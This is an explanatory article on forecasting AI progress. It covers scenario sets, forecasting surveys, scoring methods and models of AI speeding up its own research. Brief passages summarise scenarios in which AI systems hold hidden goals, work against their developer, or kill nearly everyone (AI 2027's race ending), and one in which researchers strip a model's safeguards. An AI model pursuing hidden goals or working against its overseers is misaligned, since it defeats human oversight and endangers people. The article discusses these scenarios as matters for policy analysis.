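# Scenario forecasting of AI progress when it may outrun expectations or be slowed by society

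## What is being forecast, and what could push it off course?

Scenario forecasting means describing several courses that events could take, sometimes with a probability for each. Military planners and large companies have used it for decades. In artificial intelligence (AI), forecasters use it to ask when machines will match human experts, how soon that will change work and politics, and what might happen on the way.

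AI forecasters have to account for two opposing pressures. AI systems now do part of the research that produces better AI systems, which could make progress faster than past trends suggest. But companies, governments and the public can hold the technology back by developing it more slowly, regulating it or declining to use it.

### Capability and deployment

Some of the disagreement about dates comes from people forecasting different things. Capability is what AI can do, even if the only system that can do it hasn't been released. Deployment is how much people use it. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) add a later stage at which AI measurably changes productivity, jobs or security. They point out that a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist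 who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

A technology can work long before it changes the economy. American factories began adopting electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across manufacturing. AI's effects may come sooner because software spreads over the internet. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch.

AI use might also grow enormously even if the best models stopped improving tomorrow, because computing costs could keep falling. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* that better chips and algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

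### Overshoot and slowdown

An overshoot is AI progress that runs ahead of what forecasters expected. A slowdown is AI progress or use that falls behind its past trend, for any reason. Progress can therefore overshoot without accelerating, if forecasters expected a slowdown. In December 2025, for example, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, thought it more likely than not that the trends on AI tests would slow within a year or two. If those trends continued at the same pace, progress would overshoot his forecast.

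Slowdowns have three broad causes. One is a technical limit, where researchers have the money and the machines but their methods stop producing progress. Genewein and colleagues note that fast growth in finite systems usually levels off into an S-shaped curve, and they think the current approach could reach its limits by the end of the decade. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes Kokotajlo's two main candidates for such a limit, difficulty learning continually after training and difficulty learning from as little data as people need.

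Even with methods that still work, AI progress could slow if chips, electricity, investment, skilled staff or data ran short. Genewein and colleagues think companies may get around a data shortage fairly smoothly by training AI on the results of its own actions, in simulations and in the real world.

In a deliberate slowdown, which several authors call "pacing", companies or governments choose to slow AI progress. The causes of a slowdown can overlap. If a government restricts chip sales, the slowdown is deliberate on the government's part, but an AI company that can't buy the chips experiences it as a shortage.

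The division matters for reading published dates because many exclude only deliberate slowdowns. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that they had never been clear about this. Their supporting documents implied that they had allowed for non-technical delays, but some of them had explicitly assumed none. They now forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as is technically feasible. Such a forecast still allows for scarce chips and staff, but if there is a real chance of a pause, anyone who reads it as a plain prediction will expect AI too early.

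### Trends, probabilities and stories

The simplest method is trend extrapolation, which means measuring how fast something has grown and assuming it will keep growing at that rate. Genewein and colleagues do this for effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by gains in how efficiently developers use it. Computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year, spending on hardware by 2.5 and algorithmic efficiency by 3. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10, so three more years at that rate would bring a thousandfold increase.

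Anyone can check that arithmetic, which is a great strength of the method. But the method doesn't estimate how likely the trend is to last. For that, the AI Futures Project uses a rough rule that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it already has. Small errors in the growth rate compound, so if the true rate were 5 times a year, three years would yield a factor of 125. Effective compute is also an input, and nobody knows exactly how much capability it produces.

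A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen by a certain date, such as a 30% chance of a given milestone by 2030. Forecasters get these probabilities from surveys, betting markets, mathematical models and judgement, often in combination. In late 2025, a model from Eli Lifland, also of the AI Futures Project, gave a median date of late 2030 for the full automation of coding. He set his own forecast later, at mid-2032, mainly because he expected the model to contain mistakes he had not found. A conditional forecast, such as a no-slowdown forecast, gives the probability of one thing if another happens.

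A scenario describes a course of events, with or without a probability. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios as plausible futures to help policymakers. The best-known AI scenario is *AI 2027*, a single story with dated events and two endings, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and several co-authors published in April 2025. They scrapped it and started again many times until they had a version they found plausible.

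In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but specific ones let people work through what would follow. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening given the steps before it, the whole scenario has about a 35% chance. Sarma and colleagues still think such scenarios are worth having, much as defence planners prepare for a crisis without first agreeing on how likely it is.

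### Why the most likely story tends to look too fast

Forecasters often summarise their uncertainty about a date with the median or the mode. The median is the date with equal probability on either side, and the mode is the single most likely date, or in practice the most likely year. The two can be years apart, as in this invented forecast for an AI milestone.

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
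|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 18% | 28% |
| 2029 | 13% | 41% |
| 2030 | 10% | 51% |
| 2031 to 2035 | 24% (about 5% a year) | 75% |
| 2036 or later, or never | 25% | 100% |

The most likely single year for the milestone is 2028, but the cumulative probability does not pass 50% until the very end of 2030. A writer who wants to depict the most likely outcome will choose 2028, yet this forecaster gives a 72% chance that the milestone arrives after that year and only a 10% chance that it arrives before. The story will therefore probably look too fast in hindsight, even if the forecast was sound.

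Real forecasts are also skewed toward later dates. In December 2025, Lifland gave the automation of coding a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, a median of mid-2032 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2085. The early date is five years before the median, and the late one is more than fifty years after it. Kokotajlo is known for expecting AI very soon, but Toby Ord calculates in *broad timelines* that Kokotajlo's forecast gave transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later still. This skew makes sense because a breakthrough can bring an event forward only by the few years that remain, whereas a war, a financial crash or a hard technical problem can delay it indefinitely. A writer who always picks the most likely next step also leaves out accidents that are each unlikely, even though some of them will happen.

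This confusion has affected coverage of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began writing. By publication it had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031, so the story's year was closer to a mode than a median. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes several newspapers for comparing the old mode with the new median when the group released longer forecasts at the end of 2025. Kokotajlo's median had in fact moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, so measuring from 2027 overstated the change by about a year.

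The story did look too fast at first. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had described, a figure they later raised to 75%. A skewed forecast makes this likely but not certain. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that reality had moved five months ahead of the story on one measure, how much AI was speeding up its own development.

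### The measures and the milestones

Two measures of capability come up often. The first is the time horizon, from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs an AI on the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the AI's success rate as the tasks get longer and finds the length at which success falls to 50%, or to 80% for a stricter version. Sarma and colleagues report a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. This means the model succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person nearly five hours, though it may have spent much less time on them itself.

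Kokotajlo called the time horizon trend the best single source of evidence available in late 2025, but was nervous about relying on it. Longer tasks cost far more to build and to time. Because of a quirk in the curve-fitting, a model that gets better at some tasks can end up with a shorter horizon. Worst of all, nobody knows whether full automation would require a horizon of a month or a hundred years. If the horizon grows at a steady exponential rate, Kokotajlo's model puts the automation of coding in 2034, five years later than if the growth rate itself rises.

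The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, into a single scale. Individual benchmarks stop being useful, often within two years, as models approach full marks. The ECI avoids this problem because many models have taken both older and newer tests, so Epoch can estimate how hard each test is and how able each model is, and place them all on the same scale. Only differences on the scale are meaningful, so a model at 160 points is not twice as capable as one at 80. In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead put the leading models at 161, rising by 15 points a year. A single number hides the fact that AI systems can be superb at one kind of work and poor at another.

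Neither scale has a mark on it for the moment when AI can replace people, so forecasters define milestones separately. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the Automated Coder as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. (*AI 2027* used a somewhat more demanding milestone, the "superhuman coder", so dates for the two are not directly comparable.)

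Besides coding, research involves choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results, a skill the group calls research taste. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone covers both coding and research taste. It is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI.

Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), a still broader milestone, is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the AI Futures Project's model, a system qualifies if it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. All three milestones concern capability, so a company could have an Automated Coder and still keep all its engineers, and outsiders might not know it had one.

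### Scoring a forecast

The usual grade for a probability forecast is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25.

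In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems in mathematics, by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts said 81% and another quarter said 30%. Genewein and colleagues' list of achievements of 2026 includes an AI-built proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. The official prize problem allows for such a force, so the proof counts as a solution. An expert who said 30% has a squared error of (0.30 − 1)², or 0.49, and one who said 81% has a squared error of about 0.04.

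One question is little evidence of a forecaster's skill, since events with a 30% chance happen three times in ten. Over many questions, forecasters can expect to score best by reporting what they believe, because the score squares their errors. A forecaster who believes 30% can expect an average score of 0.21 by saying so, compared with 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.30 for saying 0%, where lower is better.

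Scoring AI forecasts early makes people who expected fast progress look more accurate than they are, because a question about whether something will happen by 2040 can resolve as "yes" in 2026 but cannot resolve as "no" until 2040. And if governments impose a long pause, nobody can score forecasts that were conditional on there being none. Sarma and colleagues count the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Some forecasting platforms have a good record on short-term questions, but that record may not carry over to events without precedent.

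In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was responsible for much of the gain (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). While METR was still working on its assessment, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down.

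## How do published scenario sets divide up the future?

A scenario set has to reduce countless possible futures to a handful that people can discuss. Some sets vary only how fast AI improves. Others also vary how widely people use it, who controls it and whether countries cooperate.

Scenario sets also differ in how they treat society's response. In some, a new law or public anger changes the course of AI. In others, people protest after losing their jobs to AI, but AI carries on as before. Some sets leave society's response out.

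### Dividing by the speed of progress

The simplest sets vary only the pace of AI improvement. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four such scenarios for 2030. It was written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | What it still needs from people |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Many tasks that take people hours, but not reliably | Detailed instructions, background information and checking |
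| Progress Slows | Well-defined tasks that take people hours or days | Clear tasks, guidance and review of important decisions |
| Progress Continues | Many professional computer tasks that take people a month | A general direction and limits on what it may do |
| Progress Accelerates | Match or surpass people at most or all kinds of thinking | Collaboration where necessary, since it can pursue and revise broad goals alone |

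The scenarios draw on a research review, expert interviews and foresight exercises. Extrapolated trends, such as the length of software tasks that AI can complete, make them more concrete. Each scenario also includes scores from 1 to 5 for nine AI abilities, including language, creativity and robotics. Variants change the mix of abilities. In "Forgetful AI", for example, progress continues but memory lags behind.

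One of the main disagreements behind the four scenarios is about scaling. For more than a decade, AI models have improved predictably as developers gave them more data, more computing power and more parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Nobody can be sure that this will continue. Some experts think that today's systems mostly memorise their training data and fill in the gaps. If so, they could reach a point where more computing power no longer improves them at a reasonable cost. Other researchers dispute this, and Hobbs and colleagues cite evidence that advanced models reason to at least some extent.

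The scenarios are defined by what AI can do in 2030, and society's response plays almost no part in the division. An international treaty and a shortage of data could therefore both lead to Progress Stalls. A government would want to know which had happened, because a treaty can collapse overnight, while a data shortage probably can't end that quickly.

Hobbs and colleagues don't assign probabilities to their four scenarios. They judge the evidence too weak to rule any of them out, and the experts they consulted had little confidence in their ability to predict the pace of AI progress.

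The lowest scenario, Progress Stalls, is already out of date. It describes AI at roughly its level in October 2025, the cutoff for the paper's information. By February 2026, when the paper came out, METR's 50% time horizon had reached about 12 hours, up from nearly five hours in November 2025. AI progress could still stall, but it would now do so at a higher level than the scenario describes.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the OECD scenarios to show how widely AI's capabilities in 2030 could vary. This is not an independent endorsement, because members of the report's writing team contributed to the OECD paper and Bengio was one of the experts thanked in it.

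### Combining several uncertainties

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) varies six factors, so it can describe a world where AI improves slowly but spreads quickly, which a set that varies only the speed of progress can't. Officials built it using morphological analysis, which involves listing the main uncertainties, defining two extremes for each, combining the extremes in every possible way and discarding the combinations that make no sense.

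They first did this in 2023, with help from more than 70 experts. Five uncertainties with two extremes each gave 32 combinations. Removing the implausible ones left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

For the 2026 update, the officials rewrote the scenarios but kept most of the framework. They made job losses a separate dimension, because how widely people use AI and what it does to employment are different questions. Each scenario now has a score from 1 to 5 on these six dimensions:

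- **Capability:** how far AI improves and where it matches or exceeds people.
- **Distribution and model access:** how many companies and countries compete at the frontier, and how easily others can get the best models.
- **Security:** whether AI stays under control and how much harm malicious users do.
- **Adoption:** how widely people use AI and how much they let it do on its own.
- **Labour displacement:** whether AI mostly replaces workers or mostly helps them.
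- **Global cooperation:** whether countries agree on common standards or fight over the technology.

The scores are relative to what could plausibly happen by 2030, so a 1 for capability still means AI substantially better than in 2026, and a 1 for adoption still means widespread use.

Progress slows in two of the five scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier. It continues in Augmented Growth, where people keep control of most tasks and the economy booms, and in Transformation Economy, where AI displaces large numbers of office workers. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks from 2029, and some systems have hidden goals.

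The two slow scenarios both score 1 for capability, but Slow Burn scores 1 for adoption and Open Frontier scores about 3. In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because of limits on computing power, specialised data and model design. Companies use AI but rarely trust it to work alone because they worry about mistakes and legal liability. Populist parties also campaign against AI.

In Open Frontier, a geopolitical conflict disrupts the chip supply. Businesses can't get enough computing power to run the most advanced models, so they switch to cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and which have nearly caught up. Competition keeps prices low, and AI spreads much further. Malicious use spreads too, and the security score falls from 4 to 2.

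AI use could therefore grow considerably even if progress slowed. The Government Office for Science adds that companies could keep finding better ways to build existing models into products. A forecast of capability alone would miss the difference between these two futures.

In this set, society's response affects how much people use AI but does not set the pace of research. Public opposition holds back adoption in Slow Burn, and social and legal concerns help keep people involved in most decisions in Augmented Growth. The officials left out any new UK government policy so that departments could test their own policies against each scenario. They acknowledge that public trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption, especially if its loss led to major government intervention, but the set does not cover such intervention.

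They also generally assume that more capable AI will be used more. They say laws, culture or restricted access could lead to the opposite, but none of the five scenarios combines very rapid progress with tightly limited use. This is a serious gap for anyone studying what happens if AI progress exceeds expectations and society strongly resists it.

As with the OECD's set, AI progress has started to exceed the low end of this one. In both slow scenarios, AI in 2030 is still poor at producing new insights. The AI-built proof about the Navier–Stokes equations in 2026 suggests that AI had passed that point, at least in mathematics, within months of the scenarios' publication.

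The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, applied the same method to more variables. It began with 25 factors and kept nine that would affect major decisions and were as independent of each other as possible. It turned each into a yes-or-no question. One is whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster. Another is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, have a binding agreement that restricts the development of powerful models.

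Nine yes-or-no questions give 512 combinations of answers. The team looked for pairs and triplets of answers that were inconsistent and removed every combination that contained them. For example, it ruled out an all-out AI race between the United States and China in a world where AI could not automate research, because neither government would have enough reason to race. It grouped the remaining combinations into about ten storylines and revised them using comments from 20 experts.

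CFG also left out some plausible combinations. It dropped futures in which powerful open-weight models exist but nobody misuses them on a large scale, because it considered them less useful to policymakers, though not unlikely. Readers therefore can't infer an event's probability from the number of scenarios that include it. If four of the five scenarios in a set contain a disaster, the set's authors may just have thought disasters were worth planning for.

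CFG's *The future of AI* contains five stories with two endings each. It organises them by whether automated research makes progress fast or gradual, and whether one dominant developer or many competitors control advanced AI. The two endings of each story share the same early years, then diverge after an event.

In Plateau, for example, AI companies run short of good training data and investors lose patience. In 2027 the leading company gambles on one enormous training run. In one ending the run disappoints, share prices crash, and AI becomes a cheap and useful tool. In the other the run succeeds, and a competitor soon releases an open-weight model of similar ability. A research collective then breaks that model's safeguards, uncensored versions spread online, and hackers use them in a wave of cyberattacks. People protest in major capitals, and governments ban the open publication of large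 models.

In that second ending, harm from AI provokes a public reaction, which then changes what companies may release. CFG's framework also allows for a deliberate slowdown, because an international agreement is one of its nine variables. In the Diplomacy story, a major AI accident sharply slows the growth of computing power used for training.

CFG defined a public backlash as more than 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut down AI progress completely. It left this out of its final nine as an "upstream" factor, meaning one that matters mainly because it makes other things, such as a treaty, more likely. This omission keeps the number of combinations manageable, but it hides how public opinion leads to policy, even though one of CFG's main conclusions is that many people underestimate resistance to AI.

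The official and think-tank sets resemble each other partly because some of the same people worked on them. Hobbs and Docherty, who wrote the OECD paper, contributed to CFG's scenarios, as did Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project. CFG also used the earlier UK scenarios to support its choice of method. Agreement among the sets is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the teams had worked separately.

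### Following one story

A single detailed narrative covers far fewer possibilities, but it can show how one event leads to the next. In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to automate its own research. China steals one of its models, and the two countries race to develop more advanced AI. In October 2027, a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's newest AI may be working against the company. The public is furious, and a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the AI.

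The story then splits into two endings. In the race ending, the committee carries on because it fears losing to China, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain restricts the suspect system, brings in outside researchers and builds AI that people can understand and control. The delay lasts only months, and superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task) still arrives. A small group of people ends up with enormous power. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast episode about the group's later work, sum up the two endings as extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

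Public reaction has only a weak influence on which ending occurs. It helps force a decision, but the same leak and public anger come before both endings. The outcome depends on how a few officials weigh the danger of the AI against the danger of falling behind. The story gives no probability for either ending, although its authors separately published probability forecasts for some of its milestones.

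In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, released *AI 2040*, a very different scenario subtitled *Plan A* because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to prevent runaway AI self-improvement and verify each other's compliance. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a decade of work on making it safe and spreading its benefits widely. The group believes it would have arrived in 2030 without the agreement.

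A deliberate slowdown, though not a halt, is the main cause of everything that follows in *AI 2040*. Rodriguez and Cox write that growth would still be extremely fast by today's standards. Kokotajlo told the news site Semafor that his group were "not exactly de-growthers". Semafor also reported criticism from people who want AI to advance faster and reject the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. These critics dispute the need for the plan, but their objection doesn't address whether the two governments could carry it out.

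Scott Alexander, a writer who worked on *AI 2027*, called Plan A a "wish list" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Foresight specialists call this a normative scenario, one that describes a future its authors want, so the lack of an agreement would not make it a failed forecast. The group calls the plan "plausible enough to aim for" but attaches no probability to the deal. The 2030 date, by contrast, is a forecast that assumes no slowdown, and events could prove it wrong if governments did not slow AI development.

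None of the five works gives probabilities for its scenarios or endings. They differ much more in how they treat society.

| Scenario set | What separates the futures | Society's response |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, by Hobbs and colleagues | How capable AI is in 2030 | Mostly absent |
| UK, by the Government Office for Science | Six scored dimensions | Limits use, but new UK policy is excluded |
| CFG | Speed of progress and concentration of control, then a turning point in each story | An outcome in some stories and a cause in others |
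| *AI 2027* | One decision after a leak | A cause, though it can fail to slow AI |
| *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project | An agreement between the United States and China | The main cause |

### Asking experts which scenario will happen

Another approach is to describe a few scenarios and ask experts how likely each one is. The Forecasting Research Institute did something similar in 2025, and the results show that such questions can easily go wrong.

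The institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of monthly surveys. It puts the same questions to more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, AI company employees and policy researchers. About 60 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the public also take part. Participants give numerical forecasts and explain their reasons, and the institute can score many of the answers later.

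In the first results, reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), about half the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

One question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. In the rapid scenario, AI could outperform any human software engineer, write prize-winning novels and do years of research in days or weeks.

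Experts in the survey predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. On average, they predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress and 28% slow progress. The institute first reported the 23% as the average expert's probability of rapid progress, but the survey had no question about how likely each scenario was.

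A share of votes and a probability are different things. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 10% to choose it anyway. The average vote share she should expect is:

(0.20 × 90%) + (0.80 × 10%) = 26%

Another expert might be sure that progress will fall between moderate and rapid, and that 26% of the panel will call it rapid. Both experts would give the same answer, though their beliefs about the future are very different.

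The best answer also depends on how the institute scores it. LEAP uses squared error, which rewards giving the average, so the first expert should say 26%. If it used absolute error, she should say 10%, because she thinks that is by far the more likely result. Few people filling in a long survey would work this out, and at least one participant later said he had misread the question.

Two readers raised these problems online in November 2025. One of them also argued that even "slow" progress required impressive advances, so respondents had no way to say that AI would improve less than that. He worried that the label "slow" would push people towards higher forecasts.

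The institute's researchers replied that participants only had to choose the best match, so progress slower than the slow scenario would still count as slow. They said some participants had complained that this scenario had already happened. They asked about votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but the institute can count the panel's votes and score everyone's predictions. The question was also only one of 18, so the report's main findings did not depend on it.

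They did accept the criticism of the wording, and by early December 2025 the revised report stated that the average expert thought 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario. The revision corrected the description of the result but could not establish what each participant had meant.

The complaint that the slow scenario was too ambitious looks weaker now, at least for software. METR's estimate of a 12-hour time horizon by February 2026 suggests AI was already near the slow scenario's standard for coding, although freelance jobs are messier than test tasks. That evidence doesn't apply to the scenario's household robots, and a scenario that combines many abilities can be too cautious about some while being too ambitious about others.

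A later survey asked for probabilities. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used nearly identical scenarios and asked how likely each was to be the best match in the judgement of an expert panel. The average answers were:

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
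| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

All three figures for rapid progress are below LEAP's 23%. The wording may explain part of the difference, but the surveys had different participants and took place at different times, so nobody can tell how much.

Karger and colleagues also asked how the economy would fare in each scenario. The median economist expected annual US growth of 2.5% in the second half of the 2020s, or 3.3% if AI progress was rapid. The experts disagreed more about the long-run economic effects of very capable AI than about whether it would arrive. Scenarios that differ only in AI capability, as the OECD's do, therefore leave out the larger source of disagreement about growth and jobs.

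LEAP's own questions have improved too. In April and May 2026, it asked for the probability that more than half of the panelists would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It defined AGI as AI that can outperform nearly all professionals at almost all non-physical work, at a reasonable cost. The outcome still depends on the panelists' opinions, but it is either yes or no, so the answer is a real probability. The median expert said 80%.

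The experts' median date was 2050, but they were told to assume that the panel would agree at some point. With an 80% chance that it ever agrees, the probability that it does so by 2050 is only about 40%.

### Should scenarios come with probabilities?

The official sets deliberately omit probabilities. The Government Office for Science distinguishes risk, where people know the possible outcomes and can estimate their chances, from deep uncertainty, where they may not even know what could happen. It argues that calculating probabilities can't resolve deep uncertainty. A department can still test its plans against each scenario and change any that would fail badly.

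CFG considered assigning probabilities to its scenarios but decided against it. It wanted policymakers to think about the decisions that could lead to each future, and not dismiss any as unlikely.

Assigning probabilities to the UK scenarios is also difficult in practice because they are not mutually exclusive. The future could combine parts of several or move from one to another, so probabilities that add up to 100% would make little sense. The set also leaves out new UK policy, so any probability would apply only if the government introduced none.

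The record of energy forecasts gives some support for exploring futures that look unlikely. AEI's *Hits and Misses* describes how solar power has grown far faster than the International Energy Agency projected. When forecasters keep underestimating a technology, asking "what if?" may teach more than limiting the scenarios to what seems plausible today. The same analysis also gives readers of plans such as *AI 2040* a reason for caution, because the agency published scenarios showing how much nuclear power the world would need to cut emissions quickly, and actual output has trailed every one of them since 2010.

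The strongest evidence against leaving out probabilities comes from climate science. *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality* (Pielke and Ritchie, 2021) argues that scenarios meant for exploration came to be used as predictions. In 1990 the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, borrowed the term "business as usual" for a scenario of where the world was heading. Many later studies relied on RCP8.5, a scenario with extremely high emissions, and often treated it as the expected future. Scenario developers had insisted that a single best guess was "neither desirable nor possible". Pielke disputes this view in *Neither Desirable, nor Possible*.

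The AI sets could invite the same mistake, because readers who are given no probabilities tend to supply their own. Hobbs and colleagues give Progress Continues no more weight than the other three scenarios, but many readers will take a scenario with that name as the default. Others may assume that each of the four has a 25% chance, or pick one in the middle as the most likely.

Scientists can learn from an extreme scenario even if it is unrealistic, because large changes are easier to detect in a model. But Pielke points out that an engineer designing a flood barrier, or an insurer setting a price, needs to know where the world is likely to go. Someone choosing between AI policies is in a similar position. For example, a £1 billion programme that would save £10 billion in the Take-Off scenario but nothing in the other four is worth buying only if Take-Off has more than a 10% chance. The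 scenarios can show that the programme would help, but deciding whether to pay for it also requires an estimate of that chance.

Even a rough probability would often be enough. In this example, the difference between a 2% and a 20% chance matters a great deal, while the difference between 20% and 40% doesn't matter. Authors could give rough ranges like these if they first defined non-overlapping events and stated which policies they were assuming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* already combines scenarios with probabilities by asking experts how likely events such as a major catastrophe would be under specific scenarios of AI progress.

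## How can a forecast include AI that speeds up its own development?

To put a probability on a scenario like Take-Off, forecasters have to estimate how much AI will speed up AI research. Extending past trends isn't enough, because people did nearly all of the research behind them. Some forecasters therefore model the speedup directly. Others look for evidence that it has already begun at AI companies and work out what would happen if it continued.

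### How the loop works

AI speeds up its own development through a research feedback loop with four steps:

1. Researchers think of ways to improve AI, write the code and run experiments, which need a lot of computing power.
2. Some experiments lead to more efficient algorithms, so a company can train an equally good model with less computing power.
3. The company combines the better algorithms with its training compute. If it has twice as much training compute as before and its algorithms are three times as efficient, its effective compute is six times as large.
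4. The extra effective compute produces a better model, which takes on more of the work in step 1.

The gains in step 2 have been large. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a model to the level of GPT-2 (2019) took about 700 times less computing power in 2026 than it did originally. It also cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power for experiments and 10% for the final training of its models. Even if AI wrote all the code, companies would need computing power to test it.

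People often call this loop recursive self-improvement but disagree about what the term covers. Some apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, and others only to AI that improves itself without human help. Cunningham and colleagues ask more narrowly whether AI progress could keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing.

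### When the loop can sustain itself

Better AI adds research labour, but researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work. Industries from farming to semiconductors have needed more and more research just to keep improving at a steady rate. AI progress can accelerate on its own only if AI adds research effort quickly enough to make up for this. Cunningham and colleagues' condition comes down to three numbers multiplied together:

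*c* × *e* × *r* > 1

- *c* is the percentage rise in AI capability from a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency.
- *e* is the percentage rise in research effort from a 1% rise in capability. Research effort combines human labour, AI labour and experiment compute.
- *r* is the return to research, meaning the annual percentage growth in efficiency that a company can sustain if its research effort grows by 1% a year. The faster ideas become harder to find, the lower *r* is.

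Suppose efficiency is growing by 10% a year, *c* is 1 and *e* is 0.5. Capability then grows by 10% a year and research effort by 5%. If *r* is 1.2, that growth in effort can sustain efficiency growth of only 6% a year, so progress slows. If *r* is 3, it can sustain 15%, so progress speeds up.

Even when the product is below 1, AI can greatly speed up research, and companies can keep progress fast by hiring people and buying chips. A product above 1 may not last, because any of the three numbers can fall, so full automation of research would not guarantee an explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines, but he would be wrong if *r* were low enough.

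In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated, using the ECI to measure capability, that the loop would sustain itself if each additional point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helped them suggested a gain of about 9% per point since the arrival of coding agents, AI systems that can write and run code with little supervision. This puts the product at about 0.6. But the 9% appeared to be rising, and the data are poor. Published estimates of the growth in algorithmic efficiency range from 1.5 to 10 times a year, and there are no public figures for how much computing power companies use to run AI researchers.

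### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model simulates this feedback loop using projections of the human workforce and the computing power available for training, experiments and running AI coders. Human and AI coders use the experiment compute to test ideas, and their research taste affects how much they learn from each test. What they learn makes the algorithms more efficient, though further gains get harder. As effective compute rises, the AI's coding and research taste improve.

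The simulation has three stages. Until the Automated Coder arrives, AI takes over more and more of the coding while people decide what to try. AI then takes over those decisions, which leads to the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). In the third stage, AI does the research itself and moves towards TED-AI and superintelligence. The pace of this stage depends on whether better research taste can make up for ideas becoming harder to find.

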